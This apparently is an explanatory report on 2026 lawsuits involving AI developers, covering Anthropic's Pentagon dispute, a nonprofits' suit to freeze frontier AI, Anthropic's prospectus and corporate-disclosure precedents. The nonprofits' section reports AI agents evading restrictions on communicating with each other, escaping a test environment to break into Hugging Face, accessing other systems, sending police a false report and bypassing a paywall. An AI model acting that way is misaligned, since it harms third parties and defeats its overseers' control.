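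The courts' disagreement over free speech may stem partly from the different measures they reviewed, rather than from the wording of the laws. Besides the designation, Lin considered the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, and both men had attacked Anthropic's opinions when they announced these measures. The appeals court was reviewing a narrower decision to exclude a product, which a refused contract term more plausibly explains. Even so, both designations arose from the same dispute and the same determination by Hegseth on 3 March, and it is hard to believe that he signed one to punish criticism and the other purely to protect military systems.

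The Pentagon may continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But Lin's decision still blocks the ban on other agencies using Claude and the order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Full courts seldom agree to rehear cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit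 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the D.C. Circuit probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November, and no decision has been reported since.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It published parts of the contract the next day and said it had three red lines: its technology must not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely resembled Anthropic's.

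The main difference was that OpenAI's contract let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". The contract barred the models from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control. OpenAI said it would protect its red lines in other ways, by running the models on its own cloud service with its own safety software and by involving security-cleared employees.

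Critics objected that a limit that follows existing law adds little to it. Anthropic had made the same complaint about surveillance. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to the laws as they stood, so later changes to those laws would not loosen the limits. Within days it negotiated an amendment stating that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman admitted that he had rushed the announcement and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

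Amodei was harsher in an internal memo on 27 February, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said "straight up lies". The memo leaked, and he apologised for its tone. The government then cited it in court as evidence against Anthropic. Lin gave it no weight as a reason for the designation, because the press published it a day after Hegseth signed.

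OpenAI's arrangement could look worse than Anthropic's under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning. If a supplier is a risk because it can stop a model from doing what the military wants, a company that runs the model and its safety software has more opportunity to do so than one that hands over a finished model it cannot access afterward. OpenAI is protected because the Pentagon agreed to these controls, but that protection might not last if the two sides came to disagree about what the controls should block.

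Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did former defence secretary Leon Panetta, retired military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. AFPI filed the only outside brief for the government.

### What the dispute cost

Anthropic's clearest losses came in the month before Lin's first order. One business partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

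That was a forecast of what would happen if the courts did not intervene. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. The evidence Lin described, however, consists of the forecast and a few examples, not a count of lost sales. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had continued to rise. Lin thought this proved little, because her order had been preventing most of the damage. But in April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

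Anthropic also benefited from its refusal when Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the following weekend. The analytics firm Sensor Tower found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app had nearly quadrupled in a day. A weekend's downloads are weak evidence of lasting income, and nobody has published a figure that separates the effect of the dispute from Anthropic's rapid overall growth. Investors still bought its shares in November, although the prospectus listed political backlash as a risk. OpenAI won military work, but nobody has reliably estimated how much the reaction cost it.

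### Refusing in public or in private

Anthropic could have refused the Pentagon's terms without saying so publicly. Whether staying quiet would have prevented the designation depends on which court was right about the motive. Lin thought the record plausibly showed that officials would have been willing to reach a quiet deal, and that they were punishing the company for airing the dispute. If the D.C. Circuit was right, the refusal alone was enough to lead to the designation. The government told Lin the same, arguing that it "would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had made no public statements.

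If Anthropic had stayed silent, it also would not have had its best legal argument. The First Amendment protects a company that speaks to the public about how the government should use AI. A supplier that loses a contract after a private disagreement over terms has a much weaker case in court.

But publicity made it harder for Anthropic to compromise. By late February, its staff and customers knew which two uses it had refused. If it had given way on either, it would have faced the criticism Google received for dropping its pledge on weapons. It told the court that removing the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A company can trade away a private contract term without anyone outside noticing, so the public has no way to object.

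OpenAI published its terms after negotiating them with the Pentagon. Critics found the gap on surveillance within days, and the Pentagon then accepted stronger wording from OpenAI, shortly after blacklisting Anthropic for insisting on its own limit. The two limits were not identical, and OpenAI had already conceded the principle of "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon may have cared less about the restriction on surveillance than about whether a supplier could impose it.

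## Warnings of catastrophe as evidence: the nonprofits' lawsuit and Anthropic's prospectus

The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Anthropic's own account of how it trains Claude when it upheld the Pentagon's designation in September 2026. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, relying on warnings that the companies' leaders had given about AI. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the nonprofits wrote in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. Their lawsuit depends on the warnings being true, unlike Florida's deception claim against OpenAI, which depends on the company's reassurances being false.

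The other plaintiffs are Public Citizen, a consumer group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

### A broad statute and five practices

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, so plaintiffs can often use the UCL to enforce statutes that do not themselves allow private lawsuits. A practice can also be unfair without breaking another law, although California's courts have not settled on one test of unfairness for consumer cases. Private plaintiffs can seek an injunction or the return of money the defendant wrongly took, but not damages. A judge decides the case without a jury.

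Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors;
- building artificial general intelligence, or AI far more capable than people;
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers;
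- deploying AI that its developers may be unable to contain.

None of these is a breach of a published commitment. The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an interference with a whole community's health or property. The property includes computer systems, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026).

The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on 12 November, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). They also want the court to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

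The nonprofits argue that the companies' systems already do harm without being asked to, and that the companies know more capable systems could do far worse but have no reliable way to prevent it. They say that continuing anyway is therefore unlawful or unfair, that it has cost them money, and that a court should stop it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The strongest evidence for the first part of the argument is an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Hetzscholdt writes that the agents found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. They exploited software flaws to reach the internet and then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofits allege that hundreds of agents escaped and that OpenAI did not discover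 the intrusion until days later.

OpenAI can hardly dispute the main facts, since it acknowledged the incident and Hugging Face published its own findings. METR, an evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also investigated parts of the incident.

The complaint opens with this intrusion and then lists other incidents. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database, and another tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and Claude got around a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. These incidents vary a good deal in seriousness, and getting around a paywall is nowhere near a catastrophe. They also involve only two of the five developers, so a judge who held OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion could still ask for evidence of what Meta had done.

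Hetzscholdt objects that the nonprofits treat an incomplete understanding of AI models as if it were an inability to control them. He points out that nobody can predict exactly how an aircraft or a new drug will behave, but society permits both because people can test and monitor them. The comparison partly helps the nonprofits, because a regulator must approve a new airliner or drug before the public uses it, while no federal regulator has to approve a new AI model.

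### The executives' warnings as admissions

A court normally excludes hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof that it is true. A party's own admissions are an exception, because a party cannot easily object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself. For a company, the exception generally covers statements by people it authorised to speak for it, which would include a chief executive talking about the company's business. The company can still explain or contradict the statement at trial.

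The nonprofits quote at least one warning from each developer, but some are much easier to use as admissions than others.

| Developer | Warning quoted in the complaint | Difficulty in using it as an admission |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | He wrote it ten months before OpenAI announced its existence |
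| Anthropic | Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was about a 25 per cent risk of AI's future going "really, really badly" | He was estimating the outcome for AI as a whole, not for Anthropic's models |
| SpaceX's AI companies | Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023 | The first remark predates every AI company Musk has founded |
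| Google | A 2025 Google DeepMind paper described harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" | The company published the paper itself, but as research on how to prevent such harms |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns", including whether people can keep control of it | He named a problem to manage and did not estimate how likely harm was |

Another of Altman's remarks from 2015 is the most likely to reach a headline. He said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added that in the meantime there would be great companies. The remark is weak evidence about OpenAI, because it sounds like a joke and Altman made it before OpenAI existed. It might still help to show what he believed when he took charge of the company.

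The First Amendment protected Anthropic when it criticised the Pentagon, but it probably would not keep these warnings out of court. The nonprofits want to use the warnings to prove what the companies knew, not to punish anyone for speaking, and courts generally allow speech as evidence of knowledge.

### What a general warning can prove

In a California nuisance case, it matters whether the defendant knew of the danger. In 2017 a state appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes. The companies were liable because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The nonprofits could argue that AI developers are doing the same, except that the developers have announced the danger themselves.

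But the paint companies knew that a particular product harmed people in a particular way. Altman's fears in 2015 do not show that OpenAI knew its test environment would fail in July 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much better evidence, because it described the risk that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could bypass the company's own controls. After July, neither kind of document was really needed to prove knowledge of the risk, because OpenAI knew what had happened and its competitors could read about it.

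The executives' warnings therefore help the nonprofits' case most on harms that haven't happened yet. There is no past human extinction to cite as evidence, so the nonprofits have to rely on expert opinion, and the defendants employ many of the experts. A judge can stop a nuisance before it does any damage but usually wants proof that the damage is probable, not just possible. Even Amodei's 25 per cent is well short of that. A judge might accept a lower probability because the harm would be so much worse, but there is no obvious precedent for weighing a risk to all of humanity.

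The companies can also point out that a warning usually comes with a reason for continuing development. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, arguing that stopping alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. A judge who accepts the warning as sincere would have to address that reasoning but could reject it.

### Standing, and which law the companies broke

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The nonprofits say that advances in AI forced them to divert resources from planned work, Australasian Lawyer reports. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. Under that ruling, an organisation can sue if it spent money or staff time responding to a practice that threatened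 its existing mission, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit itself.

The rule probably helps Public Citizen more than the Alliance for Secure AI, which would find it harder to describe work on AI as a diversion from its usual activities. The nonprofits also have good reason to prefer a state court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation cannot give itself standing in federal court merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

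It may be harder to identify the law that the companies broke. No California statute forbids developing artificial general intelligence. Hacking comes closest to an existing offence, but the state's main computer crime statute punishes people who "knowingly" access a system without permission. The nonprofits emphasise that the agents acted without human control, but proving this would make it harder to show that anyone at OpenAI knowingly broke into Hugging Face. They could answer that a company that keeps deploying such agents after several break-ins knows well enough what will happen.

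That leaves nuisance and the vaguer idea of unfairness. The companies will probably cite SB 53, the California law that lets them develop powerful models if they publish and follow a safety framework. Courts do not let plaintiffs use the UCL against conduct that another statute clearly permits. But the legislature did not declare in SB 53 that building such models is lawful whatever the danger, so the law may be more useful to the companies as a policy argument.

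Causation is also a problem, because the nonprofits must connect their spending to the particular practices they call unlawful rather than to the general arrival of AI. If a judge rejected the claims about superintelligence and accepted only the one about hacking, the nonprofits would have to show how much of their work the break-ins had caused.

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers doubted anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster before it happened. Their doubts seem justified for a legal claim about extinction, but less justified for a claim about agents that have already broken into other people's computers.

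### Whether a court would order a freeze

The proposed freeze does not match the evidence very well. The models that attacked Hugging Face and misled the Philadelphia police existed before 12 November, so the companies could keep using them under a ban on more capable models. An order to test models in properly isolated systems, or to monitor agents while they work, would address those incidents more directly. The nonprofits would reply that today's systems are "the least capable they will ever be", and that the freeze is meant to prevent future incidents, not just a repeat of past ones.

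A judge would also need a way to decide whether one system is more capable than another. A new model might be better than its predecessor at writing software and worse at chemistry. A developer can improve an old model's performance by giving it better tools or more time on each problem. A freeze might also prevent a company from replacing a dangerous model with a more capable one that is easier to control.

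The order would bind only the five developers the nonprofits sued. That is better than binding one, and it weakens OpenAI's objection in Florida that it wanted rules for the whole industry. But the order would not reach developers in China or other American developers. California judges can refuse a UCL injunction that would draw them into complicated economic policy, and many would consider this case a clear example.

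A court is more likely to grant a narrower order. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) notes that eight states that sued OpenAI in October want it barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. "Human values" is vague, but a company could at least try to meet the condition. The nonprofits' request to stop AI from directing AI research is similarly limited, since human researchers could continue their own work.

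Meta declined to comment on the lawsuit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed an answer by 13 November. No ruling had been reported as of early December 2026.

Some of the same companies also face a lawsuit over the opposite conduct. AI users in Florida and California allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google illegally restrained competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports. A settlement with the nonprofits in which the companies jointly promised to slow down might strengthen that claim. A judge's order would be safer for them in this respect, because they would be obeying a court rather than making a deal with one another.

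### What Anthropic told investors

The nonprofits could also quote a newer admission. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file before it can sell shares to the public. It published the full document, including the prospectus, on 26 October.

US rules require a company to describe the important risks of buying its shares. Anthropic's description took 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). This warning is similar to a mock risk factor drafted earlier in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, in which a company could not guarantee that its products "will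 not precipitate the collapse of civilization".

Anthropic also listed its dispute with the Pentagon, a possible political backlash and Amodei's reputation among the risks. These warnings concern risks that its public positions create. Amodei has said that people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible conduct, so investors had reason to care if that reputation were lost or led to another fight with the government. A shareholder who lost money that way would have trouble claiming that Anthropic had not disclosed the risk.

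Anthropic described "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" in an amendment filed on 10 November, and the nonprofits quoted the phrase two days later. By their account, Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm. Investors need to know this because Anthropic might have to pay for such a disaster itself. In the lawsuit, the same words are evidence that the company knows how many other people could be hurt.

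Anthropic's description of its plans may help the nonprofits more than anything it wrote about catastrophe. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Recursive self-improvement is the first of the practices that the nonprofits call unlawful. A business plan concerns the company's own conduct, while a prediction about AI in general can be disputed over whose AI the speaker meant. The plan also shows how much Anthropic would lose if the judge banned the practice, and the judge would have to weigh that loss.

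### Why securities law rewards warnings

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, Anthropic can be liable even for honest misstatements in its registration statement. Its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that underwrote the offering can be liable too, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The State of AI noted before the filing that four of the world's largest banks would underwrite the offering. This potential liability gives the directors, officers and banks their own reason to prefer a document full of warnings.

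If Anthropic had assured investors that its safeguards prevent Claude from breaking into other people's computer systems, a single break-in would have shown the statement to be false. A warning that Claude might do this would have made it hard for investors to say, after a break-in, that the company had misled them. The warning also has to be up to date. Claude models had already broken into three organisations' systems before the filing, so Anthropic could not safely describe such break-ins as purely hypothetical.

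Public statements by staff can make it harder for a company to omit a risk from its prospectus. A few weeks before the filing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". The State of AI reported that he put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade and said that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If Anthropic had then omitted the risk, an investor could have quoted him to show that the company knew of it.

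### The safe harbour that does not cover first offerings

Even a reasonable forecast can turn out to be wrong. In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. A listed company is generally protected from private securities suits over a failed forecast if it identified the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It is also protected if the investor cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false.

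Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no past public forecasts that investors can compare with its results, and it has an incentive to be optimistic. Buyers also have few other sources of reliable information.

If Anthropic predicts in next year's annual report that its safety research will keep up with its models, the safe harbour will probably apply. To defend the same prediction in the prospectus, Anthropic would have to depend on the older, judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings alongside a forecast can make it unreasonable for an investor to rely on the forecast alone. Anthropic therefore had even more reason than an established company to include detailed warnings.

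The safe harbour would not have stopped the nonprofits, because it applies only to private lawsuits under federal securities law and they sued under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Injured users and state attorneys general can also quote the prospectus. Rule 407 often keeps safety measures taken after an injury out of evidence, but no equivalent rule excludes warnings.

Anthropic's executives chose to give speeches about the dangers of AI, but the company could not have stayed silent, because the law required it to describe material risks once it decided to sell shares. It can choose how it describes Claude to customers. An attorney general could compare the marketing phrase "safe, accurate, and secure" with the risk factors and ask why investors heard so much more about the danger than customers did. Anthropic could answer that "safe" describes Claude as people use it now, while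 the risk factors mostly concern what later models might do, but each incident involving a current model weakens that answer.

### Whether the prospectus was frank

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length is a poor measure of candour, however, since Quantinuum, a quantum computer maker, used 50,400 words, and Mowshowitz found much of Anthropic's filing repetitive.

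Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones. His criticism is persuasive when the filing is compared with what Anthropic's own people have said. Amodei has estimated the risk at one in four, but the filing's "could" would be just as accurate for a risk of one in a thousand, and an investor would surely want to know which the company had in mind.

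Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained instead that the company wrote at length about risks to shareholders but little about risks to everyone else. He argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, for the public. A prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, so the omission is not surprising. Safety frameworks and reports on new models partly serve the purpose he describes, though Anthropic does not face Section 11 liability for mistakes in them.

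A risk factor also does not commit the company to anything. Anthropic can warn of extinction and release a new model the next day without contradicting itself. Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed training its next model, which the risk factors neither required nor ruled out.

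Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a week after the nonprofits sued. As of early December 2026, no investor is reported to have sued the company over its safety statements. Investors who sue under Section 11 can generally recover only if the shares have fallen below the price they paid or the offering price, whichever is lower, so a suit is more likely after a serious incident than before one. Anthropic would then defend itself with the same warnings that the nonprofits are using against it.

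## Corporate responsibility claims in court: Nike, Goldman Sachs, BP and later cases

Courts have ruled on very few of the claims against AI developers, but for more than twenty years they have decided similar disputes over what other companies said about their factories, ethics, safety and effect on the climate. Judges have mostly asked whether anyone could check the statement against a record. Investors have usually lost when the statement was too vague to check, but consumer groups have sometimes won over equally vague statements.

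### Nike's statements about its factories

In 1996 and 1997, news reports alleged that workers who made Nike's shoes in Asia were underpaid, abused and exposed to toxic chemicals. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said the workers earned double the local minimum wage on average, received free meals and health care, and worked in conditions that met local safety laws. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements to publicize a report it had commissioned from Andrew Young, a former US ambassador, who found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

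Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued Nike in 1998 under California's false advertising law and its Unfair Competition Law, the statute that the four nonprofits have now used against AI developers. At the time, anyone could bring such a case on behalf of the public, so Kasky did not have to show that he had bought Nike shoes or lost money. Nike argued that its statements were part of a political debate and that the First Amendment protected them. Two lower courts agreed and dismissed the case.

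The California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in May 2002 by four votes to three. The First Amendment gives less protection to commercial speech than to political speech, and none to commercial speech that is false or misleading. In *Kasky v. Nike* (California Supreme Court, 2002), the majority found Nike's speech commercial based on the speaker, the intended audience and the content. The speaker was a company that sold shoes. The audience included university athletic departments, which bought them in large quantities, and Kasky alleged that Nike had also written its press releases to influence shoppers. A letter to a newspaper supported his allegation. In it, Nike's director of communications asked readers to remember "during the shopping season" that Nike led the industry in improving factory conditions. The content consisted of factual claims about Nike's own operations, which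 Nike was in a good position to check.

The majority concluded that a company making factual claims about its products or operations to promote its sales "must speak truthfully". Nike's opinions on globalisation, or on how much responsibility American companies should bear for foreign factories, kept full protection even when they appeared in the same letter. Justice Ming Chin dissented, arguing that the ruling handicapped one side of an important debate because Nike's critics could make factual mistakes without facing the same lawsuits.

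Under the ruling, an executive's opinion about whether governments should slow down AI is political speech. A developer's account of how it tested a model describes the developer's own operations, so California could treat it as commercial speech if the developer published it partly to win customers. The main dispute would be over the audience. A developer could say that it wrote its safety framework for governments and researchers, but Nike had addressed its press releases to the general public and the court still found a commercial audience.

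No court decided whether Nike's statements were false. The US Supreme Court heard arguments in April 2003 but declined to rule, and Nike settled that September. According to Nike and Kasky's joint announcement (Nike, 2003), Nike admitted no liability and agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories. That was a small sum for a company whose revenue had reached $9.2 billion in 1997. Adam Kanzer of Domini Social Investments, which had supported Kasky in court, was uneasy that the money went to an association Nike had helped found.

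California adopted a stricter rule on private plaintiffs in 2004, and Kasky probably could not bring the same case under it. The attorney general still could, and the court's definition of commercial speech still stands.

### Nike stops reporting and starts again

Nike published a corporate responsibility report in October 2001 but stopped publishing such reports a year later, while it was asking the US Supreme Court to take the case. When it settled, it announced that it would not publish its report for 2002 and would continue to limit its public appearances and media work in California. Its general counsel, Jim Carter, said many other companies and organisations were also worried about how the ruling would affect public reporting. Forty media organisations had warned in a brief that the ruling would discourage businesses from talking to reporters, according to the Reporters Committee for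 Freedom of the Press' *Nike settles controversial First Amendment case* (2003).

Observers disagreed about how real the danger was. In *The Implications of the Nike and Kasky Settlement on CSR Reporting* (2003), Mallen Baker of the British group Business in the Community called Nike's decision the clearest possible sign of the damage. Kanzer thought Nike was exaggerating. He noted that its website still carried information about its labour practices, and he expected companies to keep telling their side of the story because doing so attracts investors and customers. They would "just need to be more careful that what they say is accurate".

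Nike also had a tactical reason to stay silent. It was arguing that the ruling had frightened it out of speaking, and continuing to publish would have weakened that argument. But this cannot explain why Nike waited another year and a half to publish after the settlement ended the case.

In April 2005 Nike published a 108-page report and, for the first time, the names of the factories that made its products. Its chairman, Philip Knight, said in the announcement that Nike had been "fairly quiet" because of the lawsuit but had kept working on the problems (Nike, 2005). An outside committee of trade unionists, investors and campaigners reviewed the report, and Nike printed the committee's comments unedited. Nike's claims were now easier to check than before, since a union or a journalist could visit a factory on the list. The 2004 change in the law may have made Nike more willing to publish,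 but Nike said it released the list because the benefits to workers and the industry outweighed the competitive risk.

### What investors can and cannot sue over

Kasky's case concerned customers, but in the American securities cases investors claimed that a company's statements about its good conduct had kept its share price too high. The table gives the wording at issue in each case, with Nike's for comparison.

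| Statement | Court | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nike: factory workers received a "living wage" and worked in lawful conditions | California Supreme Court, 2002 | Kasky could proceed; Nike settled | Nike was stating facts about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes |
| Hewlett-Packard: "build trust in everything we do" | Ninth Circuit, 2017 | Investors lost | An ethics code expresses aspirations |
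| BP: "We are making good progress in addressing the recommendations of the Baker Panel", a review of its refinery safety | Federal district court in Texas, 2012 | Claim survived a motion to dismiss, but investors could not pursue it as a class | A court could compare the progress with the recommendations |
| Massey Energy: "we have a better safety performance than the industry" | Federal district court in West Virginia, 2012 | Claim survived; settlement of $265 million | Accident and injury records could prove it false |
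| Goldman Sachs: "Our clients' interests always come first" | US Supreme Court, 2021; Second Circuit, 2023 | Investors lost their class and dropped the case | The words were too general to connect with the later fall in the share price |

Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in August 2010 after the company investigated his relationship with a contractor and found inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union pension fund, Retail Wholesale, sued because Hurd had publicly promoted the company's Standards of Business Conduct while violating them.

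The Ninth Circuit ruled against the fund in January 2017, calling the code "inherently aspirational". The court reasoned that the code expressed a view of how staff should behave, and that no reasonable investor would have read it as a guarantee that every employee, including the chief executive, always behaved that way. It also worried that treating an ethics code as a factual claim would turn almost any executive misconduct into securities fraud, since securities regulations encourage every listed company to publish one.

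The Ninth Circuit left open the possibility that a statement about ethics could mislead investors. If Hewlett-Packard had announced that it had investigated its executives and found no violations, a court could have compared that claim with what the company knew.

### BP and Massey: safety claims with a record behind them

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP, which operated the well, had told investors for the previous three years that its safety was improving. An explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed fifteen people in 2005, and a panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, had recommended changes afterward.

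In *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2012), Judge Keith Ellison dismissed claims based on BP's generic statements but allowed claims based on more specific ones. Some of these were still not very precise, such as BP's statement that it had made "real progress" on process safety, according to Mondaq's *Southern District of Texas Offers Guidance as to the Types of Representations*. That might have been puffery in another company's report, but BP had tied its progress to a published list of recommendations. A judge could compare the list with what BP had done and assess whether "progress" was an honest description.

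Ellison thought the accident and BP's earlier safety failures supported the claim that it had "seriously overstated" this progress, as quoted in The D&O Diary's *BP Deepwater Horizon Securities Suit, Though Narrowed, Survives Dismissal Motion* (2012). He also allowed claims that BP had exaggerated the size of the spill it could handle, and that it had knowingly retaliated against workers who raised safety concerns while denying it. The retaliation claim is the simplest kind of case, because BP had denied specific conduct and the investors had evidence of it. Ellison dismissed most of the individual executives from the case.

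The investors then had trouble proving how much the safety statements had cost them. To sue as a class, they needed a way of calculating damages that worked for all of them. Ellison explained in a ruling (reproduced by the law firm Berman Tabacco, 2018) that their first model gave the same figure whichever statements a jury found false. They then sought damages for the whole fall in the share price after the explosion, arguing that BP had hidden the risk of such a disaster. But some investors would have bought the shares even if they had known that the safety programme was behind schedule, perhaps at a slightly lower price, and would have lost most of the same money when the rig exploded.

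Investors found it much easier to recover money over BP's false figure for the leak than over its exaggerated claims of progress on safety. In 2014, Ellison refused to certify a class for the safety statements, and an appeals court agreed with him the following year. He did certify a class of people who bought shares after the explosion, when BP was telling the market that the well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day, though the true figure was many times higher. BP paid $175 million to settle those claims. It had already paid $525 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, over its statements about the leak.

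Fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, had told investors that the company was safer than the industry as a whole and that its safety programmes "far exceed the law". According to Robbins Geller, a law firm that represented the investors, Massey also reported every year that its rate of injuries causing lost working days had fallen.

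Investigators found evidence that these claims rested on false records. The federal mine safety agency found that managers sometimes kept two sets of inspection books, an accurate one for the company and a sanitised one for inspectors (Insurance Journal, 2012). One miner said that Massey would pay injured men to sit in the bathhouse or stay at home so that nobody had to file an accident report. Judge Irene Berger refused to dismiss the investors' case in March 2012, reasoning that Massey had hidden its real safety record and that the hidden danger materialised in the explosion.

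The investors put their losses at more than $1.2 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alpha Natural Resources Settlement Wins Court Approval*. Alpha, which had bought Massey, settled for $265 million in 2014, so no jury decided whether Massey had defrauded the investors. A criminal jury later convicted Blankenship of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of lying to regulators and investors about safety. One of the statements at issue in that trial was that Massey did "strive to be in compliance with all regulations at all times". Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that such statements were deliberately false, and a company can strive to comply and still fail.

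Judges have continued to dismiss claims over statements they consider opinion or puffery. In 2018 a federal judge in Texas found that all but one of the challenged statements about well safety by the oil company Anadarko were opinion or "corporate cheerleading", and dismissed the case with permission to amend it, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Southern District Of Texas Dismisses Securities Class Action* (2018). In 2022 a judge in New York let investors in Peabody Energy, a coal company, sue over what it had said about a fire at one of its mines, but dismissed their claims about its other statements. A&O Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* (2022) reports that he found those statements to be puffery, opinions or protected forecasts.

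### Goldman Sachs and the share price

Goldman Sachs told investors that its clients' interests always came first and that it had "extensive procedures and controls" for dealing with conflicts of interest. In April 2010 the SEC accused it of selling clients an investment called Abacus without telling them that a hedge fund had helped choose the assets and was betting against them. Goldman's shares fell by about 13 per cent that day. Shareholders sued, and in 2012 the trial judge, Paul Crotty, declined to dismiss their claims on the ground that Goldman's statements were puffery. The two sides then disputed whether the shareholders could sue as a class.

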